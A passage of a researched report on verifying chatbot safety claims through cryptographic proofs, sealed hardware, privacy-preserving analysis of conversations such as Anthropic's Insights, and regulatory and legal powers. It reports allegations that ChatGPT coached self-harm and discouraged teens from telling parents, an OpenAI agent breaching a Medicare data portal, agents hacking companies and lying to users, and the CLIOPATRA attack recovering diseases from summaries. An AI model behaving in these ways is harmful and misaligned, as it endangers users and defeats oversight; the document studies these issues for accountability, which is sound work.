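The auditor demands proof immediately after the reply because the provider can delete its recorded scores if nobody requests proof within a set time. A family that finds a conversation weeks after a death might be too late to request it.

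*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a single calculation, then reveals those of a few connected neurons for the checker to verify. This takes milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds for a proof with Llama-2-7B. However, each check reveals a few of the model's weights.

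### Checking text that stays encrypted

A user might want someone other than the provider to run a safety check without seeing the conversation. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) built SealCall for a related problem. It checks actions that AI agents propose, such as sending an email or changing a file. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

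A program the user trusts summarises the task, the proposed action and the relevant history as a list of numbers, then encrypts the list. The outside checker compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. Only the user's program can decrypt the scores, and it blocks the action if any score is too high.

The researchers tested SealCall on 1,252 tool calls, 535 of them unsafe. It reached an F1 score of 0.840, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. At a different threshold, with an F1 of 0.812, it caught 82% of the unsafe actions and wrongly blocked 15% of the safe ones. The encrypted and unencrypted versions made the same decision in all 760 comparisons, so encryption did not reduce accuracy. Each encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds on average. With text preparation on the user's side, the total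 was about 0.66 seconds, not counting network time.

Luo and colleagues did not test SealCall on crisis conversations, where its error rates would be a serious problem. If 500 of a million messages showed signs of suicidal thinking, a checker with these rates would catch about 410 of them and raise about 150,000 false alarms. SealCall also did badly when only the context changed, and recognising risk in a conversation depends heavily on context. The researchers wrote 80 sets of four cases in which the proposed action stayed the same but the user's permission for it changed, and SealCall did not get all four right in any set.

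The method assumes that the checker does the agreed calculation honestly, because a dishonest one could return a false score. The result also goes only to the user's program, so the method would not by itself give regulators or researchers a failure rate.

### Proof that a safeguard ran

A provider could use any of these techniques to prove that its system included a self-harm classifier, even if the classifier's threshold was so high that it never raised an alarm. Schnabl and colleagues' signed statement was accurate even though the model it described sometimes produced toxic output.

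Even so, this kind of proof could settle some disputes, such as the one over self-harm detection in the Gavalas case. If an enclave had included the classifier and signed its score for each message, the family could learn whether the classifier ran and what scores it gave. Clinicians would still have to judge whether those scores should have led to action, but that is easier to argue about than whether the classifier existed.

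The proof covers only what the provider puts into it. An enclave's measurement normally describes the software at launch, so it doesn't cover a threshold or hidden instruction that the provider loads afterwards unless the program hashes that too. Song's first version leaves out external classifiers, though a provider could commit to a classifier separately in the same way as to the main model. The list of approved measurements is also only as reliable as the people who inspect the software behind it. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the software and its build instructions, and keeping only the weights secret, so that anyone could rebuild the image and see what it does.

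Enclaves also move trust to the hardware manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the enclave used, whether the list of approved software is up to date, and the manufacturer's system for checking signatures. In the Nitro prototype, Amazon both designed the enclave and ran the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' chips, so that people can choose which manufacturer to trust. But a flaw in any of the chips could leak the model or the secret test.

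Researchers have broken the protections of several commercial enclaves, some by observing side effects of the encrypted computation and others by interfering with the processor or its memory. Manufacturers fix these flaws, and because the measurement identifies the software version, users can refuse to trust versions with known flaws. Neither step helps with evidence produced before a flaw was discovered. If a provider offered a two-year-old signed statement in court, the other side could reasonably ask whether somebody could have forged it.

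The biggest weakness of using enclaves to verify chatbots may be physical access. According to the survey on cryptography and AI, enclaves are designed to resist software attacks, such as those from a compromised operating system, and confidential computing products are therefore collaborations between chip makers and cloud companies. This works well if a provider rents its servers from a cloud company that has no stake in the provider's claims. But a provider that owns its data centre has physical access to the chips used to check its own claims.

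A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem, but people still have to trust the software that checks it. FlashProve comes with a slow checking program, which its developers proved accepts only valid statements, using Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics. The faster program meant for everyday use has no such guarantee, although it gave the same result as the slow one on every test proof.

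### Which consumer services offer this

Some consumer services already use enclaves with remote attestation. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. Meta announced a similar system in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, and Google did the same for some features on its Pixel phones. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the messaging app Signal, runs its models in enclaves that the user's device can check.

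The best-known chatbots are a different matter. Anthropic has published research on running its models this way, in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, to protect both its weights and its users' data. But when it released FlashProve it had not revealed any plans to use that system in its own products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*

The services that do offer attestation mainly use it to prove that the company cannot read or keep what users write. This benefits users, but it also means the provider has no transcript to hand over after a death and no records for counting failures, as with models that run offline.

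## Studying private conversations without reading them

A provider that keeps its logs can have a language model evaluate the conversations, so that people see only totals. The best-documented tool of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

### How Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original version of the tool. It works in five steps:

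1. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user wants help with. Claude answers it for every conversation in a random sample, under instructions to leave out private details.
2. If the question is multiple-choice, the software simply tallies the answers. If it is open-ended, the software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers.
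3. The software drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again leaving out private details.
5. Claude rates each description for privacy, and the software removes any that reveal too much.

The researcher sees only the categories and the number of conversations in each. The 2024 version cost about $49 for every 100,000 conversations.

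Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial transcripts they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final categories.

When Anthropic uses the tool to look for misuse, its safety staff turn off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of them can trace results back to individual accounts. In one such analysis, Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The ratings and flags generally matched, but the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role play with sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit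 text. An outsider checking a provider's suicide classifier would want the same kind of comparison, but outsiders have so far used only the version with the privacy steps turned on.

### Three outside studies

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups choose the questions for studies of its usage data. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026), the company says it believes this was the first time external researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. One of the groups was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The shares in the table come from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

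| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with AI | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Conversations | 249,834 from the Claude app | About 250,000 from the Claude app | About 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| Open-ended categories altered or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in those categories | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

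No outside researcher saw a private conversation. Each group wrote its questions and tried them on the public WildChat conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran the tool, paid for it, and read every category before passing on the results.

The contracts let Anthropic object only on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, including results that made Anthropic look bad. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the groups' descriptions of the tool. It also released the data the groups had received, so other researchers can check the analysis.

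Anthropic says it altered or removed only categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, and that it explained each change to the researchers. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes the removals more broadly, reporting that Anthropic took out conversations that had not complied with its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. On either account, these changes hardly affect a study of office work, but they would matter a great deal in a study of safeguards, because a category about getting round a safeguard is direct evidence that the safeguard can fail.

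Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project because the category's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per category and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

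### Badly worded questions

The pilot also showed that Claude answers a question about every conversation, even when the conversation contains no evidence either way, a weakness Anthropic acknowledges. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it, because they seem to prefer sitting still. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and has no option for "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them.

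The descriptions can exaggerate too. Claude's instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, so a group of replies that merely agree with the user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". A company could therefore misuse the tool by wording a question so that few failures appear, and a hostile researcher could word one to make failures seem widespread.

Nobody in the pilot could read the conversations to notice such mistakes. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. Anthropic decided that outsiders could not do the same, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect substitute because its users tend to chat casually or write fiction. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations.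 Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted the results.

The Stanford group tested each question on only ten WildChat conversations, which the researchers labelled by hand and compared with Claude's labels. At first the labels agreed 56% of the time, and the researchers reworded the questions until they agreed on all ten. This is weak evidence that the questions work on other conversations, because the wording was adjusted to fit those ten. Even perfect agreement on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%. On some five-point scales Claude tended to choose the middle value, so the researchers switched to six-point scales, which have no middle. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check any of the labels against the Claude conversations and expect that some are wrong.

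METR had a better way to check its results. It asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and found that estimates of this kind correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. For conversations about suicide, the closest equivalent would be to have clinicians label transcripts that users had agreed to share, and compare their labels with Claude's.

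Clio's 94% accuracy score covers only the topic of a conversation. The 2024 paper did not validate labels for the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the score in support of them. Judging whether Claude responded safely to someone in distress involves both kinds of label, so the score does not show how accurately Clio can do it.

Anthropic also advises against using open-ended categories to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, even though about 10% of conversations cover several topics. Multiple-choice questions work better for this, as long as one of the choices is "nothing notable".

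### What CLIOPATRA recovered

The privacy protections in Insights depend largely on Claude following instructions to leave out information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that this can fail. They attacked their own copy of the system, built from Anthropic's published description, rather than the live one. They filled it with chats from WildChat and invented medical conversations that each mentioned a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. Their simulated attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom, and used the categories the system published to try to work out the disease.

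With 1,000 chats in the system and Claude models running it, the attacker named the right disease for 34% of the targets, or 39% with help from a language model. A language model that guessed from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. A more cautious attacker, who named a disease only when the categories revealed one, named one for 17% of the targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy of the system that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

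The attack worked less often on larger datasets. In these tests, the attacker knew five symptoms and the system ran on Claude models.

| Chats in the system | Targets whose disease the cautious attacker recovered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Even at 100,000 chats, the cautious attacker was right about every disease it named. A model rates each description for privacy, but this check flagged none of the 163 categories that gave away a disease across the four model families the researchers tried. More than half of those categories got the best possible privacy score. In a separate test, the attacker recovered a secret access key from 56 of 100 invented coding conversations.

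When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the overall risk and described several defences it was considering, including better filtering of sensitive content. In its August appendix, Anthropic considers it possible for attackers to tamper with the data beforehand, but far too difficult for the reward, partly because it announces a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack, and that the pilot gives the researchers and their acquaintances advance knowledge of a study's design.

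Both sides have a point, but random sampling probably protects users more than the percentages suggest. Suppose people had 100 million conversations with Claude during a study. A sample of 250,000 would have a one in 400 chance of including any particular conversation. With the 2% success rate, the attacker would have roughly a one in 20,000 chance of learning what that conversation contained. Someone with hundreds of conversations on the same subject would be at greater risk. The researchers also used Claude Haiku 3, a model from 2024, for the first step, and newer models may follow privacy instructions better.

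The reassurance that any one person is unlikely to be in the sample is weakest for safety research, because studying rare events such as suicidal conversations takes a much larger sample.

### Differential privacy

Nobody can say exactly how much privacy Insights provides, because that depends on how Claude behaves. Differential privacy, by contrast, sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, whatever else an attacker knows. It does this by adding random noise to results before publication.

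The definition compares two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. M is the program that turns a set of conversations into a published result, and E is any collection of possible results. The program is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions to this limit and can be zero.

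Suppose a provider wants to publish how many crisis sessions its chatbot handled badly. The count is 41 with Ana's session and 40 without it. Before the provider publishes the count, a program adds a random whole number to it. That number is 0 with probability 1/3, 1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, 2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at each step.

| Published count | Probability without Ana's session (true count 40) | Probability with Ana's session (true count 41) |
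|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 39 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 40 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 41 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 42 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 43 | 4.2% | 8.3% |

In every row, one probability is exactly twice the other, and the same is true for all counts outside the table. So e<sup>ε</sup> is 2, ε is about 0.69 and δ is zero. An employer who thought there was a 50% chance that Ana's session was among the failures could raise that estimate to at most 67% after seeing the published count.

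The published count is within 3 of the true count 92% of the time. With 500 crisis sessions, the published failure rate would usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the real one. The rate would still be useful with this much noise, so a provider cannot reasonably cite differential privacy as a reason to publish nothing.

The protection is weaker for people who have more sessions. The calculation above covers one session, but if Ana had 20 bad sessions, the factor of 2 would become 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. To keep it at 2 for all her sessions together, the provider would need about 20 times as much noise, and the typical error would grow from about 2 to about 40. An error that large would make a count of 40 useless but would hardly matter for a count of 40,000. Answering several questions about the same sessions also weakens the protection. Ten answers, each with a factor of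 2, could together have a factor of about 1,000.

### Adding a guarantee to text summaries

Insights produces written descriptions as well as counts. Adding noise to a count protects it easily, but there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence, and Tamkin and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using differential privacy. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem by publishing only what it can derive from noisy counts. Kairouz, who worked on *URANIA* at Google, also co-wrote *CLIOPATRA*.

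Urania sorts conversations into groups with a method that adds noise, and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model chooses up to five words per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts how often each word was chosen, adds noise to the counts and keeps the words with the highest totals. A language model then writes the group's description from those words alone, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the model ignores its privacy instructions.

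To measure how many topics are lost to Urania's privacy protections, Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public chats and checked what share of the topics in Clio's results also appeared in Urania's. Each ε value in the table is the sum of the privacy-loss allowances for Urania's separate steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | How many times likelier one conversation can make a result | Topics covered |
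|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 17 | About 24 million | 72.3% |
| Low | 14 | About 1.2 million | 46.1% |
| Medium | 8 | About 3,000 | 27.1% |
| High | 5 | About 150 | 7.8% |

Even the "high" setting has a much weaker guarantee than the example with Ana, and the system still missed more than 90% of the topics at that setting. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared, but small ones, such as crisis conversations, are likely to be among them. Noise can also create topics. If it pushes the measured size of an empty group past the threshold, Urania describes the group using random words from the list, so a published category may correspond to no conversations.

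The quality of the descriptions suffered much less. A language model preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored them separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with even weaker privacy settings. When ε was 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases that the cautious attacker named were correct, depending on the model, compared with all of them on Clio. When ε was 50, the figure for Urania rose to between 58% and 100%. The formal limit is practically meaningless at either setting, so the noise gave some protection that the mathematics did not guarantee.

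Urania still requires users to trust the company that runs it, which holds the conversations and could skip adding the noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that removes much of the need for this trust by running the analysis in sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment. Google already uses it to learn which topics people record in its Recorder app. The user's device encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A separate program, also in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list. A small language model then sorts the transcript into a category, the software adds noise to the totals, and only these noisy totals leave the hardware.

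The programs are open source and their fingerprints appear in a public log, so an outsider can check, without Google's help, that nobody could inspect the raw transcripts directly and that the system added the promised noise. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who watches the timing of the programs or the length of the encrypted data might still learn something, and that the guarantee covers one upload rather than everything one person sends.

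The guarantee reduces accuracy somewhat. To calculate how much noise to add, the system must cap each upload's contribution, and it ignores anything above the cap. It sets the caps automatically at about the 83rd percentile and uses some uploads only to choose them. The model that sorts the transcripts is also small, with 4 billion parameters, though Google planned to run much larger models on graphics processors.

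A bigger problem for checking safety claims is that Google designed the system to prove that the analysis is private, but not to prove what it measured. The public list fixes the noise and the programs, but Google loads the language model and its question separately while the system is running. The privacy guarantee holds whatever the question is, so if a provider used this design to publish a failure rate, outsiders could be confident that nobody had read the conversations but could not tell whether the model had looked for dangerous replies or only rude ones. A provider could fix this by adding fingerprints of the model and the question to the list. The system also does not stop the operator from adding fake uploads, so a provider could lower its failure rate by submitting invented conversations that went well.

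### What these tools could check

None of these tools can test a case claim, since a published result that showed what a chatbot told one person would violate that person's privacy. They could help with some process claims. Insights can tally other data attached to a conversation, so a provider could include whether its self-harm classifier flagged the conversation.

Their main use would be to estimate how common something is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) used Insights this way to report on the company's election safeguards, based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% of conversations included a request that broke Anthropic's election rules. The second figure amounts to about five conversations, or fewer if it covers only US users. With a count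 of five, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. The figure also describes what users asked for, and a safety claim would need to include how often Claude complied.

A study of crisis conversations would run into the same problem. If 0.05% of conversations showed signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT messages, a sample of 250,000 would contain 125. If Claude replied badly in 10% of those, there would be about 12 failures. With a minimum group size of 50, the figure Annamalai and colleagues used, the software would drop the failures from the results. A reader could sometimes recover the missing number by subtracting the other categories from the total, which Anthropic does not consider a privacy violation unless it exposes someone.

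A larger sample would solve this. To find 50 failures at a failure rate of 1%, a provider would need 5,000 crisis conversations, which would take a sample of about 10 million conversations. Analyzing all 10 million would cost only about $4,900 at Clio's 2024 price. The labels would still include false alarms and missed cases, as any classifier's would.

An outsider cannot confirm that the provider analysed the right conversations. Anthropic drew the samples for the pilot and left out conversations from its business and API customers. If a provider published a daily code computed from its whole log, it could later prove which conversations the log contained. An outsider could then pick the sample at random, but no group in the pilot had this option.

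The provider also runs the model that judges the conversations. In all three studies, Claude assessed conversations it had taken part in. If it misses a veiled hint about suicide when talking to a user, it may well miss the same hint when it labels the conversation. The worst failures would then go uncounted, and a model that misses more hints could look safer. Outsiders could test for this by having clinicians write several hundred crisis conversations with known correct labels and asking the provider to mix them into the sample. If Claude labelled only 60% of them correctly, readers would know how much to trust its other labels. Using a competitor's model as a second judge would also help, although the provider would have to let that model process its users' conversations, perhaps inside sealed hardware.

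Finally, the provider chooses who may study the conversations. Anthropic picked the three groups partly because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. That is understandable for a first attempt, and the contracts protected the groups' independence, but all three studied how people use Claude, not how often it fails people in danger. Anthropic says it is still deciding how far it can expand the programme, and it is not obliged to accept a proposal to study those failures.

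Researchers outside the companies have tried to build an alternative to the companies' reports from conversations that users agreed to share. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate" those reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets into a collection of 85,633 exchanges between about 5,000 users and 52 models. The collection is useful for comparing how people use different chatbots but far too small to check how chatbots respond to people in crisis. At OpenAI's estimated rate, it would contain about 43 messages with signs of suicidal thinking, fewer than one per model.

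## What regulators and courts can demand to see

The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot got their results because the company agreed to the studies. Regulators and courts can compel a provider to hand over information, but most of their powers cover only documents the provider writes. The table groups the main powers as of December 2026 by what they cover.

| Power | What it reaches | Chatbots covered | Status |
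|---|---|---|---|
| California's yearly reports | A count of crisis referrals and a description of protocols | Companion chatbots, probably including some general ones | Start in July 2027 |
| EU serious-incident reports | The provider's account of a death or serious harm | Few chatbots, but the largest models behind them | In force for models, later for high-risk systems |
| US inquiries and subpoenas | Written answers and internal documents | Any | In use |
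| UK information notices | Written answers, documents and test results | Some | In force |
| EU researcher access | Data the public cannot see, possibly including conversations | ChatGPT, perhaps only its search function | Starts in January 2027 |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | Whatever the judge finds relevant and proportionate | Any | In use |

### Reports that providers write

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

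Each report must state how many times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe the company's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. Reports must not contain personal information, and the office will post the data online.

The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise when more users are in crisis, when the company gains users, or when its classifier becomes more sensitive. A company whose classifier misses half of all crises would report about half as many referrals as an equally large competitor whose classifier misses none, so its users would seem to have fewer crises. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The law also limits the report to the listed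 items, so a company that wanted to disclose its classifier's failure rate would have to publish it elsewhere.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The number of detections would have added little, because a product that shows a hotline number whenever it detects a risk will report nearly the same figure for detections and hotline displays. The second figure would at least have described the chatbot's side of the conversation, but it would have counted harmful suggestions together with the direct questions that crisis counsellors learn to ask.

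Adam's Law, a major revision in 2026, left the section on yearly reports unchanged, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September, repealed the old duties towards users whom a company knew to be minors and replaced them with stricter rules, most of which start on 1 July 2027.

Adam's Law partly provides the freeze on dead users' logs discussed earlier. If a company has warned a parent about an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must keep the relevant conversations in an exportable form for at least three years. It must not delete the account during that time. The duty covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, and does not mention classifier scores or staff notes. A company may respond to an imminent threat by connecting the child to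 a crisis line instead of telling a parent. Going by the summary in the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, that response alone would not trigger the duty to keep records.

An earlier draft of the law could have made investigations harder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June draft that would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours by default, unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would have protected teenagers' privacy, but a family that learned of the conversations a week later would have found them deleted. The final law stops the chatbot from using old conversations by default but does not require companies to delete them.

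The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents, including deaths to which an AI system directly or indirectly led. The category is based on uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices, and does not include ordinary chatbots. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws. The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI covers chatbots, but it produces no evidence about conversations. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that this duty has applied since August 2026.

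The AI Act also requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. But the provider decides whether its model led to the harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that argues this in court has good reason not to file a report suggesting otherwise.

California has a comparable rule for the largest models, SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). The law defines these incidents mainly as catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, so one user's suicide would not normally count.

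In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A regulator that relies on companies to report incidents cannot investigate an incident until the company reports it.

### Documents on demand

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies test and monitor for harm to children before and after launch, and how they make money from users' engagement.

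The FTC used a power that lets it demand written reports without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. These reports can be good evidence for process claims, because lying to a federal agency is a crime. They are less useful to the public, which may wait years for a summary. The FTC ordered similar reports from social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

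State attorneys general have been more confrontational. The California committee's analysis cites a letter in which 42 of them told AI developers that flattering and delusional replies are "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. In June 2026 several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about the safety of its users. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would respond "constructively" and pointed to protections such as age prediction and parental tools. Condon asked a dozen attorneys general for details but got no replies, so at that point outsiders did not know which states were involved or what they had asked for.

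In Britain, Ofcom can send any service covered by the Online Safety Act an information notice, a legal demand for whatever information Ofcom needs to enforce the Act. The notice can require a company to test its own systems and show Ofcom the results. A company that ignores a notice risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. These fines can be hard to collect from foreign companies. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a notice, and 4chan refused to pay. The Act also covers some chatbots but not others, which limits both Ofcom's use of these notices and what coroners can get through Ofcom.

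The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, can also issue information notices, and its powers cover any chatbot that handles personal data in the UK. In 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot My AI, especially for children. It closed the case in 2024, after Snap wrote a more thorough assessment. The case was about the quality of Snap's risk assessment, not what My AI had told users.

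### The EU's access for researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives outside researchers a legal route to company data. This route covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and gave it until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status, and that OpenAI counted about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function.

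ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves it unclear whether the duties cover ordinary conversations. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026), the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and also searches the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision doesn't appear to separate these functions, and that Snapchat's designation covered its social network but not its messaging service. But OpenAI has to assess the risks of its search engine and "related systems", and they see a case that the chat function is one. If OpenAI successfully argues that it isn't, researchers might get data about a teenager's web searches in ChatGPT but not about the conversation that followed.

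The DSA gives researchers access to data that is already public, which is of little use for studying private sessions. For other data, they have to apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. For ChatGPT, this will normally be Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which supervises the service with the Commission. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists the conditions, which include disclosing funding, protecting personal data, showing that the data is necessary and proportionate, and using it only for the proposed research. The regulator can also require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025).

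The necessity test will be difficult to apply to crisis conversations. Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 messages with signs of suicidal thinking, to check OpenAI's claims about its replies. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain such signs, so a random sample would need about two million messages, nearly all of them irrelevant. The regulator might decide this is too much and have OpenAI select the relevant messages with its classifier, but the researcher would never see the ones the classifier missed. A better compromise would be to let the researcher's software search the two million messages inside the secure environment, so that people read only the messages it selects and a small random sample of the rest.

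OpenAI could also object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that the regulator and the researcher would have little opportunity to verify such an objection, partly because companies' published data inventories need not be complete.

### Suing over the safety claim itself

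A family suing over a death has to prove that a conversation contributed to it. A US state suing under consumer-protection law usually has to prove only that the company's statements were likely to mislead ordinary people about something that mattered to them. Consumer-protection suits therefore test safety claims directly, though often years after the company made them.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026), the state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. The suit cites the shooting at Florida State University and cases in other states in which ChatGPT allegedly gave information to people who later committed violence. Prosecutors had already read the chat logs from the Florida State case. The suit also alleges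 that the chatbot addicted young users and gave guidance on self-harm. OpenAI has said that it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others.

In October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while it undermined safety for profit. They say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states also cite OpenAI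 agents that hacked into other companies and lied to users.

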